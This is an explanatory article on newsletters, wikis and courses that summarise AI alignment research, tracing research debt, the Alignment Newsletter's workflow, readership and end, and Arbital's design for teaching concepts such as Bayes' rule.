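# Newsletters, wikis and courses that summarise AI alignment research

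## What problem were shared summaries meant to solve?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend, and benefit people in general. It ranges from mathematical theories of agents to experiments on large language models. It is a large part of AI safety, which also covers misuse and policy.

Since 2015, people in and around AI alignment research have run projects that condense the field's writing for shared use, including a newsletter, a wiki, an online FAQ and the reading lists of introductory courses. All of them responded to much the same complaint, that newcomers could not easily find out what researchers already knew.

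### Why the writing is hard to follow

Alignment research is hard to follow partly because it is scattered. Researchers publish at conferences and on arXiv, a server for papers that need not be peer reviewed, but also on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, cited in the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents considered the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected and analysed the field's output in *Researching Alignment Research*. They concluded that researchers spread ideas across several media to share them quickly, and that this had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

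Conference proceedings alone give a lopsided picture of AI safety research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified the papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as safety research, only 28 dealt mainly with AI control (keeping a system safe even if it works against its overseers), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. A student who read only proceedings would hardly know these topics exist, although much of the public case for worrying about catastrophe depends on them.

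Some ideas began as long informal posts and never got a settled statement. *Proposal*, the essayist Gwern Branwen's plan for merging forums with wikis, gives the example of "Reward is not the optimization target", a claim about what reinforcement learning does to a model. The LessWrong user TurnTrout argued for it over a number of posts and comments, and Nora Belrose wrote related posts. Gwern imagines a single page that would guide readers through all of these, which they otherwise have to piece together themselves.

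Research directions also change names. Reward modelling means training one model to predict which outputs people prefer, then using its scores to train another. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field's research directions, lists no events under that name after 2017. The work continued as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the history counts 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Someone who searched only for "reward modelling" would miss most of this work. A single term can also have unrelated meanings, and Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can refer to lining up two images.

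### Research debt and distillation

The resulting burden is usually called research debt, after *Research Debt* (2017), an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in the online journal Distill. The essay describes a trade-off between the energy a writer puts into explaining an idea and the energy a reader needs to understand it, and calls both interpretive labour. If N researchers all try to follow one another, each puts an amount *a* into explaining their own ideas and an amount *b* into understanding each colleague's, so the effort per person grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. Better explanation raises *a* once and lowers *b* for every reader. Research debt is the interpretive labour that nobody did, which each newcomer then has to do for themselves.

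*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. If everyone had tried to keep up with everyone else's work, each person's reading load would have grown to about 2.75 times its 2022 level, and the field's total load to about 7.5 times. In practice, people specialise instead, as Olah and Carter observe, and the field fragments where research debt accumulates.

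Olah and Carter call the opposite of research debt "distillation", which means rewriting existing research so that it is shorter and easier to understand. (Machine learning has an unrelated technique of the same name, in which one model learns from another's outputs.) They argue that a good explanation often changes the idea by finding a better notation or abstraction, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. In their view, a field therefore cannot escape its debt by having one person write a textbook, because that person's energy is "spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch", or by handing the job to people without expertise. They think plenty of people want to distil, but few do because they find no career path and few role models, and their colleagues do not count the result as a research contribution. Olah and Carter mostly reject the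 cynical explanation that researchers like to look difficult.

Five years later John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, applied the argument to his own field. In *Call For Distillers* (2022) he wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results intelligible, and that doing so takes time even for the better ones. For one of his own posts, on a mathematical definition of abstraction, he needed about two months to get from the rough mathematics to a published explanation, and he was still not satisfied with it.

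Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller takes published work and adds what its writers left out, such as the motivation, new examples and the intuition behind the mathematics. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on alignment. An adjunct distiller works beside one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. The adjunct can also speed up the research by coming up with examples while it is under way.

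The call had some effect. A post dated 23 April 2022, which links back to *Call For Distillers*, invited students to enter an AI safety distillation contest. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* described a six-week study programme that followed that September, with groups of three or four learners and a facilitator. Both schemes recruited people who were still learning, which is hard to reconcile with Olah and Carter's warning about expertise. Wentworth came to think that he had missed the main obstacle. In a comment on a critical reply, *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, he broadly agreed with the criticism and added that funders ought to find great explainers unusually easy to spot, because their work is public and legible even to people with less expertise.

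### Dated posts and maintained pages

A good explanation can still go out of date. In an exchange that Gwern reproduces in *Proposal*, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, contrasts posts, which are tied to the time they were published, with maintained pages like those on Gwern's own website. Such pages are updated regularly and serve as stable references for a concept. Gwern grants that writers can edit old posts, but says the format encourages them to publish and move on, so each post stays stuck in its original context.

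Someone who opens a post from 2019 knows to ask what has happened since, but readers tend to assume that a wiki page is up to date. Keeping it up to date means adding, correcting and replacing material after first publication, and it is hard to find people to do this work. Gwern's explanation is that writers get little reward for an anonymous consensus page, and that people able to write one would mostly rather do the research. Habryka also thinks that wikis thrive when a topic has an obvious structure, as video games do with their levels and enemies, and decay when people could divide the topic up in many ways. Alignment seems to be a topic that could be divided up in many ways.

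The Alignment Forum's own wiki page on the subject, *Distillation & Pedagogy*, is slight evidence for the worry. Its last listed update was on 21 August 2020, about nineteen months before Wentworth's call.

### How fast the literature grew

Estimates of the field's output differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. Kirchner and colleagues counted articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv. Their paper dates from June 2022, so its figure for that year cannot cover all twelve months. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, searched far more widely, using a machine classifier on a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. It estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research, though the classifier lets in some false positives.

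Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 69,290 accepted papers and kept those about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It classed general robustness work separately. A model from the same family then rechecked the selected papers and dropped any in which safety was a side note. A second model's labels closely matched the originals on which papers to keep at the first stage, but matched less well on how central safety was to them. Where the labels differed, a human reader agreed with the original ones in 73% of cases. The yearly totals are therefore approximate, but errors of that size could hardly account for the steep rise that Silva and Oduro found.

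| Count | What it covers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv | Under 20 in 2017; over 400 in 2022 |
| ETO | AI safety articles, broadly defined | About 45,000 over 2018–2023; up 312% |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety papers at ten conferences, narrowly defined | 34 in 2020; 160 in 2023; 1,282 in 2025 |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | arXiv papers on mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) | 34 in 2020; 657 in 2025 |

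The broad count is about twenty times the narrow one over periods of equal length. The narrow count is probably closer to the real workload for someone summarising alignment research, but it is a minimum, because it leaves out forum posts, laboratory reports and preprints that never reached one of the ten conferences. Conference output grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, so any summarising routine set up before 2023 began with far fewer papers to cover. Silva and Oduro left out 2026 because several of that year's proceedings had not yet appeared.

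Most of what is known about 2026 concerns arXiv as a whole, which covers physics and economics as well as computer science. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement from arXiv, reported 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited how much each person may submit while it works out rules for authors who use AI tools. The Insider (2026) reported that the limit is two papers per calendar month, and that the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years while the others doubled. The cap did not bring the total down in October, when arXiv received about 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

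Not every paper deserves a summary. Moderators described thin papers on narrow topics and single projects split into several submissions. But someone has to look at a paper before discarding it, and in Olah and Carter's terms, AI tools have made papers easier to produce without making each one correspondingly easier to understand. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) had already argued that explanation was falling behind the production of knowledge and that research debt was growing as a result.

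### Four projects and five tests

The four projects differ most basically in their unit of summary, that is, in what a single entry covers.

The Alignment Newsletter summarised papers and posts one at a time. Rohin Shah launched it in 2018, and the last issue went out in 2022. Arbital, a platform for explanations built between 2015 and 2017, gave each concept a page, and its public pages moved to LessWrong in 2025. AISafety.info, also called Stampy, is an FAQ on existential risk from AI that Rob Miles started, and each entry answers one question. AI Safety Fundamentals is a family of courses that arranges existing texts into weeks of study. It began around 2021 as AGI Safety Fundamentals and later came under BlueDot Impact. Kirchner and colleagues found 420 newsletter summaries, 223 Arbital pages and 132 Stampy entries when they gathered their dataset in 2022.

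How much upkeep a project needs depends largely on what each entry covers. A summary of a 2019 paper remains fair to that paper whatever is published later, but a page on a concept, an answer to a question or a week's reading list can become wrong because of newer work its writer hasn't seen.

Newsletters, wikis and courses are very different, but we can compare them on five criteria. Coverage is the share of the relevant literature that a project includes. Currency is how soon new work appears in it and whether older entries are still correct. Depth is whether readers can judge an argument after reading an entry, or only know that it exists. Reach is how many people use the project and who they are. Upkeep is the time and money needed to keep the project useful after it is first published.

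No project can do well on all five, because each takes time from the others. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, organises about 800 links, and its writers say they spent only about two hours on each entry. At that rate, covering the 1,282 conference papers of 2025 would take one person 2,564 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the notes would be about as shallow as the review's. At the pace of Wentworth's post on abstraction, two months for one result, the same person would finish six explanations in a year and have no time to correct the previous year's.

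## How did the Alignment Newsletter work, and why did it stop?

The Alignment Newsletter was a compromise between quick notes on many papers and careful explanations of a few. In 2019, Rohin Shah and two part-time helpers spent 15 to 20 hours on a typical issue. Issues came out most weeks for nearly four years. The newsletter then stopped for several months, returned for two issues in July 2022, and has not appeared since.

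### From a CHAI seminar to a public mailing list

The newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where Shah was a doctoral student. According to his CHAI profile page, *Rohin Shah*, he joined the centre in the fourth year of his PhD. A later remark of his implies that he had worked on AI safety for only about six months when the newsletter went public.

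Shah tells the newsletter's history in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that members take turns collecting new research papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for doing this and offered to do it alone. He was also summarising papers for his own notes, so it took him little extra work to add a short summary to each link and tell colleagues when the full paper was worth reading.

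Shah tested the format at CHAI for a little under two months. By the fourth internal issue he had more links than he could summarise, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the entries into more categories. He was cautious about going public because he thought people's willingness to try new things was a limited, shared resource. He reasoned that if several alignment newsletters had already started and fizzled out, people would have expected the next one to fail and would not have subscribed. He therefore privately committed to publishing for at least six months, as long as most other people still found the newsletter valuable. In 2019 he replaced this with a commitment to continue for three months after any decision to stop, while he worked out what should happen next.

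The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. He then announced the newsletter, and the second issue went to 141 people. At that point he was writing for technical safety researchers, to tell them what had come out that week and help them decide whether to read it.

### How an issue came together

Shah first looked for new material in other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that helped users filter new arXiv papers. By April 2019, Twitter was showing him more attention-grabbing posts and less academic work, and Arxiv Sanity, once his main source of papers, had more or less stopped working for him. He asked readers for alternatives and said that if the problem continued, he might summarise whatever papers interested him, recent or not.

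Shah told a reader that year that he could decide in about five minutes, with fairly high accuracy, whether an item belonged in the newsletter, and that reading and summarising took longer. At that rate, one person could screen the 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at ten conferences in 2025 in about 107 hours, or roughly two hours a week over a year. Forum posts and preprints would add to this, but a successor could probably still manage the screening.

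He acknowledged that his selection had gaps. He often skipped good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, because he found it hard to understand, and he had not gone back to cover anything from before 2018.

For each item he covered properly, Shah wrote a summary and usually a separate opinion. He wanted the longer summaries to be more useful than a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion combined, but he thought the opinions were probably the key feature. People write up work they believe is important, so their accounts tend to be optimistic, and an uninvolved researcher can give readers a better idea of how much the work matters. Shah recognised that he had nobody to give an outside opinion on his own posts, and he had no easy solution.

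Both texts went into a spreadsheet, along with a category and, once other people were writing too, the summariser's name. Shah had built the spreadsheet for his own use before the first public issue. He suggested that readers think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet who also happened to send out a weekly list of changes to it.

A script Shah had written then generated the email from the spreadsheet. It stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it did not recognise the summariser's name. It could also produce two versions of an issue, one for CHAI and one for the public. Because Shah had not used software designed only for newsletters, he could adapt the system as he went. When a second writer joined, he added a column and changed a few lines of code. Later he created a tag that inserted links to earlier entries, which he had been adding by hand.

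Shah (2019) estimated in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* that the remaining work took about half an hour: assembling the issue, having it proofread, correcting it, sending it out and updating the database. Subscribers received the issue by email, and Shah also posted it on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, and Rob Miles, who later started AISafety.info, recorded an audio version.

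Between issues, someone reviewing the literature on a topic could use the summaries in the relevant category of the spreadsheet to decide what to read in full. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search for its title and read Shah's summary first. Shah thought searching for a concept would help most with ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar was better for academic ones. He used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper, but he expected it to be less useful to others because the categories were his own. In 2021 Ozzie Gooen released AI Safety Papers, an app for browsing a database that included the newsletter's summaries up to a certain date. The app did not update automatically, so it fell behind as new issues came out.

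### One entry in detail

Issue 162 of the Alignment Newsletter, from 2021, has a typical short entry on Alex Flint's post "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists". The entry is in the technical alignment section, under "Problems". Its first line gives the title, Flint's name and a note that Shah wrote the summary.

Shah's summary sets out Flint's case for working on AI risk in four numbered steps:

1. AI could plausibly have a large impact, because it may be the first kind of system able to hold long-term influence or power without using humans as its building blocks.
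2. That impact is plausibly a worry, because existential risk tends to rise when humans gain power quickly.
3. People have not already dealt with the worry, since nobody has made and carried out a considered judgement about the best way to introduce AI.
4. People can probably do something about it, simply because they could take so many different actions and some of those should help.

In the two-sentence opinion that follows, Shah said that one could quibble with some of the steps but that this kind of argument basically works. He added that the argument shows only that AI risk is worth looking into, and that justifying a particular line of alignment research requires much more specific arguments.

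Someone could read the whole entry in about a minute and learn the structure of Flint's argument and a sensible limit on its use. To judge the second step properly, they would have to read the post, because that step is a broad historical claim and the entry gives no historical cases. The opinion is particularly useful as a warning to someone who might otherwise cite Flint in support of a specific research programme. Flint would be less likely to include such a warning in an abstract.

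In other entries Shah disagreed openly. The same issue covers a post by Jasmine Wang about the dispute over whether scientists should publish their methods for making bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Wang drew four lessons for AI, including that outside institutions can improve decisions and that they rarely appear without a crisis. Shah found all four plausible but rejected her further suggestion that the AI community should create its own institution rather than rely on one led by a state. He expected most of the risk to come from companies, and thought a community institution would be much worse at binding them than a state-led one.

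### Why the public issues avoided harsh criticism

Shah's disagreement with Wang was mild, and he had decided at the outset to keep his public disagreements mild. He saved strong criticism of individual pieces of research for the private version sent to CHAI, and for emails, conversations and forum discussions.

His main reason was that his first criticisms were often wrong or too strong. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to the people behind it. He expected the same of any summariser, because researchers know more about why their approach might work than they write down. He also did not want to alienate people, and he worried about information cascades, in which a belief spreads because people mistake agreement that comes from a single source for independent evidence.

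The 90% figure was Shah's guess about himself, and he did not report a count of actual cases. If he changed his mind after such a conversation, that would not always mean his first criticism was mistaken, since an enthusiastic researcher can talk a listener out of a sound objection. His argument is still fairly strong for a newsletter, because he was judging many papers a month, often outside his speciality, and a careless dismissal would have reached hundreds of people who had not read the work.

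Shah acknowledged that not saying everything he believed made him more likely to give a false impression by accident. It also meant leaving out disagreements, which he regarded as one of the main ways a field makes progress, although he thought they could take place elsewhere. Subscribers outside CHAI also could not tell whether a lukewarm opinion was all he thought or what was left after he had withheld harsher criticism.

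The policy may also have reduced the feedback Shah received. One reader commented in 2019 that it seemed sensible but made them feel less urgency about correcting anything. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, people commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, so he had few ways to find out where his summaries were wrong.

### What an issue cost and how many people opened it

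Shah published figures for the newsletter's readership and the time it took to produce in April 2019, and revisited the readership in April 2021. In 2019 he was spending about 15 hours on each issue, and two other writers together added two to five hours. Over the first year he had put in 700 to 800 hours. He would have spent about half of that reading and summarising papers anyway, so the newsletter took 300 to 400 extra hours, comparable to the time he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the writing and talks.

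At first he wanted to read a great many papers for his own education, so the newsletter added only four or five hours a week to what he would have done anyway. A year later he was less keen to read so much, and it added eight to ten, although the total time he spent had not risen.

The newsletter had 889 subscribers by 5 April 2019. It usually gained between 0 and 25 a week, with a few larger jumps. The largest after the launch period was 112, when the policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted that the newsletter was one of his favourites. Shah didn't promote it beyond the first announcement, partly because he wrote for people who already knew the basic arguments about AI safety and doubted that publicity would bring in many more of them.

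He was surprised that the list was so long, because he reckoned that even if most researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 names. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, four belonged to the community concerned with it, and three were students. He could not find five of them. The rest were sympathetic AI researchers, people at AI start-ups, and others with an interest in the subject. He had met eight of the 25, and he found it very hard to work out why the people he did not already know had subscribed.

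Just over half of the 889 subscribers, or about 450 people, opened a typical issue. The writers spent 15 to 20 hours on each issue, so it had to save each of those readers roughly 2 to 2.7 minutes on average to save as much time as it took to write.

The answer depends on whose time counts. If only the 100 to 200 researchers Shah was aiming at could benefit, and all of them opened the issue, each would have had to save between 4.5 and 12 minutes. Most people need more than 12 minutes to read a technical paper, so helping each researcher rightly skip one paper a week would have been enough.

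This is a low bar, but the calculation understates it. It treats an hour of Shah's time as equal to anyone else's, though he could have spent that hour on research. Many people who open an email read little of it, and the minutes they spend on it must be subtracted from any time saved. Shah thought the newsletter was probably worth the effort, but he was unsure what readers were getting from it.

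By April 2021 the newsletter's mailing list had nearly tripled, to about 2,400 subscribers. That was about six times the estimated size of the whole field in 2022, which was around 400 full-time equivalents.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | About 4% |
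| People following a link (subscribers × click-through rate) | About 90–130 | About 100 |

Shah was not very worried about the falling percentages. He said that people's interests change and that many stop opening a newsletter without unsubscribing. He had done nothing to attract new subscribers, who tend to be keener. His summaries now explained more, so readers had less need to follow the links, and he was covering fewer items, so each issue had fewer chances to interest them.

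The figures are not enough to separate these explanations. The last row of the table shows that twice as many people were opening an issue, yet the number who went on to a source had hardly changed. This would be expected if people were reading the newsletter instead of the papers, but also if most of the newer subscribers were only casually interested. The open rate was also an unreliable measure. Early in the pandemic it swung between less than 20% and more than 40% from issue to issue, with no values in between, and Shah could not explain why.

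### From advertisements to explanations

In 2021 Shah named two kinds of summary he had been writing. An "advertisement" states the problem and the results without really explaining how the researchers got them, mainly to help people decide whether to read the paper. An "explanation" also gives the key insights behind the results, defines jargon and provides examples, so that people can learn the paper's ideas without reading it.

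The newsletter's summaries began as advertisements for the work they covered and steadily became explanations of it. In his 2019 retrospective, Shah had already noticed that his summaries were growing longer, though he did not know exactly why. He wished he had studied other newsletters before he began, because he might have seen the value of opinions and fuller summaries from the start.

Shah's summary of Daniel Ziegler's post about "sandwiching", in issue 162, is a good example of the newsletter's explanations. In a sandwiching project, researchers take a model that can do some task better than the people training it, and try to make it use that ability as they want. Shah sets out the four things a project needs and illustrates them with the task of answering questions about a text that the model can read in full but the people rating its answers cannot.

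First, the researchers need a trustworthy way to tell whether the project has worked, and here they can compare the model's answers with those of people who have read the whole text. Second, the model must be capable of beating the raters, and limiting what the raters can read ensures this. Third, ordinary training on the raters' feedback must leave room for improvement. Finally, the researchers need a plausible plan for doing better, such as training one model to pick out the most relevant passage and another to answer from it. A student could start designing an experiment from this summary alone.

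One entry in the same issue did both jobs. It covered a report of more than 150 pages on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). Shah explained the introduction's argument, then listed points of interest by page or section. He advised anyone forecasting AI's practical effects over the next five to ten years to read the section on applications, and told regular readers that the part on AI safety probably contained little new to them.

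Some issues covered a single topic, such as an attempt to forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains, or Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. These issues came closest to what Olah and Carter meant by distillation, but they used space that could have gone to several shorter entries.

Shah expected in 2019 to fall behind the growing literature, and he did cover less of it as it grew. His summaries became longer because he had grown more selective. He said in 2021 that his views had settled soon after the first retrospective. Before then everything had seemed confusing and his opinions had changed every few months, but now he was filling in details within a fairly firm framework. He picked articles partly by how well they fitted that framework, and thought other researchers would have picked quite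 a different set.

Shah acknowledged that this made the newsletter a worse guide to the field as a whole, though he still thought it pretty good. He also warned readers not to judge work by whether he had included it. An incremental result on a known problem might matter a great deal to the world without being worth every researcher's attention, and he could be wrong about a paper's importance even by his own standards. He suggested that people short of time read only the highlights at the top of each issue, or skip the email and search the spreadsheet when a paper looked interesting.

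A spreadsheet built this way could not also be the fairly comprehensive database that Shah had thought about in 2019. Someone who searched it for a paper and found nothing could not tell whether he had rejected the paper, missed it or not got round to it.

### How contributors came and went

Shah tried to share the work. Richard Ngo volunteered in September 2018 to summarise papers on a range of topics, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. Shah found their help useful but doubted that the arrangement could grow, because coordinating writers and maintaining quality also took effort.

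In the summer of 2019, the newsletter slipped to one issue every two weeks. In his call for contributors that August, Shah explained that other work now seemed more important, that he found reading papers less useful than before, and that more material was coming out. He had a backlog of over 100 articles that he would probably have liked to send out.

Another reason he wanted more writers was that he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs as he learned more, and he thought he had become worse at presenting other people's work from their point of view. He hoped a larger team would give the newsletter a wider range of opinions.

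Shah's conditions for new writers show that he thought bringing one in took a lot of work. Applicants had to write a sample summary and opinion, and he expected the application to take one to four hours. He wanted writers likely to produce at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month so that they could learn the job. An expert in a topic the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (using mathematical proof to check software), could instead agree to cover it for six months. He also looked for a publisher who would spend one to three hours a week taking over production and perhaps improving the design.

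The call succeeded quickly. On 28 September 2019, CHAI announced in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and standard procedures. Everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

Weekly issues resumed, and Shah spent less time on the newsletter. He found the new writers easier to train than he had expected, but most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries and then effectively left. In April 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again producing most of the content.

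He did not regard this as a failure. To keep a team going he would have had to recruit new people every so often, and he had chosen not to because the newsletter was covering less and had become an account of his own views. In 2019, however, he had wanted other writers partly to balance those views. His choice was reasonable for someone short of time, but it meant that anyone who took over would have produced a rather different newsletter.

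In 2019, one reader had suggested setting up a small publishing organisation or moving the newsletter into an existing one, funded by a grant or subscriptions, and thought that editing it could soon be a full-time job. Shah replied that an organisation would have high fixed costs and little benefit. He said that the newsletter would roughly double in length if he worked on it full time, and he was already fairly sure that people did not read all of it.

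### The last issues

Issue 172 of the Alignment Newsletter opened with an apology for a long hiatus. Shah wrote that he had been very busy for several months and had also lacked motivation because he was a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to start again but would not promise a weekly issue. The audio version, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), came out on 5 July.

That issue had no research summaries, only job openings, competitions and other announcements, beginning with a survey on which resources people found most useful for learning about alignment or keeping up with it. Summaries returned in issue 173, which covered recent language models from DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Shah worked by then. The first entry was on the paper about Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind had released that paper in December 2021, so people who relied on the newsletter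 heard about it more than seven months late.

Issue 173 was the last. Its recording, dated 21 July 2022, is the latest episode of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, and the full list of issues on LessWrong, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), also ends there.

In issue 172, Shah gave reasons for the hiatus, but he expected to continue. He does not seem to have publicly announced or explained his decision to stop after issue 173, so any explanation has to be inferred from his earlier remarks and what was happening around him.

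The newsletter almost certainly didn't stop for lack of readers. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki page *Alignment Newsletter* lists more than 2,600 subscribers as of March 2022, a few more than a year earlier. The growth of the literature is also a weak explanation. That growth made complete coverage impossible, but Shah had given up on complete coverage by 2021 and was summarising fewer articles in each issue.

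His job may have played a part, since a growing role might have left him less time for the newsletter. He finished his PhD in 2020 and went to DeepMind, where he later became head of AGI Safety and Alignment, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. But the job can't have made the newsletter impossible, because he published many issues while working there before the hiatus, each with a note that the views in it were his own.

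The newsletter most likely stopped because Shah was getting less out of the work. He started it when he was new to the field and wanted to read everything, so the summaries were almost a by-product of his own learning. By August 2019 he was saying that reading papers helped him less. He had also told a reader that year that a full-time researcher like him probably did more good by doing additional research than by summarising everything. His remark about being tired of the newsletter in 2022 fits this explanation, although he did not connect the two.

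The newsletter might have survived its founder's loss of interest if another editor had been ready to take over. It had a publisher and a working script, but most of the trained summarisers had gradually left, and the selection depended on one person's judgement. The spreadsheet has had no new entries since Shah stopped writing. Its summaries can still save time for someone looking up a paper from 2018 to 2021, but it covers almost nothing published after July 2022.

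## What was Arbital meant to be, and why did so few people write for it?

Arbital depended on one person from the beginning, as the Alignment Newsletter eventually did after gradually losing its extra writers. Arbital's founders had hoped that crowds of volunteers would write it. Each page would explain a single concept, and software would arrange the pages into a course for each reader. The project lasted from January 2015 to the end of 2017 and had only about a dozen regular writers at its busiest.

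### The five-part plan

Arbital was conceived by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. In a statement of his aims on Arbital, he wrote that he had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was 15 and had failed more often than he succeeded. He partly blamed the tools. Anyone can look up the population of Melbourne on Wikipedia, but an ordinary reader who opens its page on Bayes' rule will probably get lost in the equations.

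Readers know different things, so an explanation that suits a programmer is too hard for a bright high school student, and one that suits the student would bore a mathematician. Wikipedia can't easily solve this by offering several versions of each page, because people find its pages by searching for the obvious name, and extra versions would make the site harder to navigate.

Alexei Andreev, who built Arbital with Yudkowsky, described the full plan in *Arbital postmortem*, published in early 2018. It had five parts:

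1. **Explanations.** Each page would explain one concept, and each reader would get a sequence of pages that suited their knowledge and preferences.
2. **Debate.** People would blog and comment on the site, with the discussion of each topic in one place.
3. **Notifications.** Readers would hear about new replies and articles, and writers about comments and proposed edits.
4. **Rating.** The site would work out which pages and comments were good, and would resist people who tried to game the scores. Andreev thought a good enough solution could replace review sites such as Yelp.
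5. **Karma.** Users would have scores of their own, which would affect what they could do. The team would have to decide how far a good score in mathematics should count in, say, art.

Yudkowsky hoped the debate system would eventually let people have an argument only once. The site would record every branch of the argument and who believed what, so later readers could consult it.

The team planned to work on the five parts roughly in this order, with some overlap, so the part that needed the most writing came first and the scores that might have rewarded writers came last.

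Arbital's founders mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that few people would use or trust a site that covered only that subject and was mostly Yudkowsky's work. They therefore wanted Arbital to become a general reference.

### How the software chose what to read next

The basic unit of knowledge on Arbital was a "requisite", and any page could serve as one. For each reader, the site recorded whether a requisite was not known, known or wanted. Writers marked which requisites their page taught and which it required. A help page on Arbital sets out how the software turned these marks into a reading path:

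1. It listed the requisites that the reader wanted to learn and removed any they already knew.
2. For each one left, it chose a page that taught it.
3. It looked up what those pages required and repeated the process.
4. It put all the chosen pages into a single order, so that readers learned each requisite before they reached a page that needed it.

Suppose page C requires what pages A and B teach, and page B requires what page A teaches. A beginner who wants to understand C gets A, B and C in that order, while someone who already knows A gets only B and C. When several pages taught the same thing, the software scored them and, other things being equal, chose the one with fewer requirements. If two pages required each other, it broke the loop arbitrarily.

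The team described this on Arbital as "Google Maps for knowledge". The system needed a dense network of pages to work well. If nobody had written page B, a beginner could not properly get from page A to page C, however good those two pages were.

Arbital also had "lenses", which were alternative tabs on the same page. In Arbital's example, someone who lacked the background for the main page on derivatives could switch to a lens with an easier explanation. Lenses and paths were both meant to solve the problem Yudkowsky saw in Wikipedia, by letting many versions of an explanation exist without making readers search for the right one.

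### A path through Bayes' rule

Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule to show what Arbital could do. The rule is a formula for how much to change your mind when you see new evidence. The guide opened with a question about what the reader wanted and offered four answers. These differed in whether the reader wanted the different mathematical forms of the rule and whether they wanted its wider implications.

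| What the reader asked for | Different forms | Implications | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | No | No | 3 pages |
| The basics at speed, with algebra | Yes | No | 1 page |
| The basics and why the rule matters | No | Yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | 12 pages |

The three-page path starts with a medical example. A nurse screens 100 patients for an invented disease, Diseasitis, and 20 of them have it. The test turns black for 90% of the sick patients (18) and 30% of the healthy ones (24). Of the 42 patients with a black result, 18 are sick, or about 43%.

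The next page offers a faster method. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds*, asks readers to picture a red stream and a blue stream flowing over a waterfall. The red stream carries 20 gallons a second and the blue one 80. Along the way some water drains off, so that 90% of the red and 30% of the blue reaches the pool below. Only the ratios matter. There is one part red to four parts blue at the top, and red water is three times as likely to reach the pool:

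(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

The pool therefore holds three parts red to four parts blue, so three-sevenths of the water is red. This is the same 43% as before, and someone could work it out in their head.

Readers then try a new problem, in which one widget in ten is bad and bad widgets are three times as likely as good ones to give off sparks. The odds that a sparking widget is bad are (1 : 9) × (3 : 1), which is 3 : 9 or 1 : 3, a probability of 25%. Yudkowsky points out that the widget is still probably good, but that the sparks should raise the reader's estimate that it is bad from 10% to 25%.

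The path ends with Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, which states in general form that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. By then the reader has done the calculation at least twice.

The text of each page could also change depending on the reader's path. Readers who reached the waterfall page from the medical example saw a brief reminder of it, while those who had skipped the example saw the whole problem. Only readers whose path continued to a more general form of the rule were told in the closing paragraph that it was coming.

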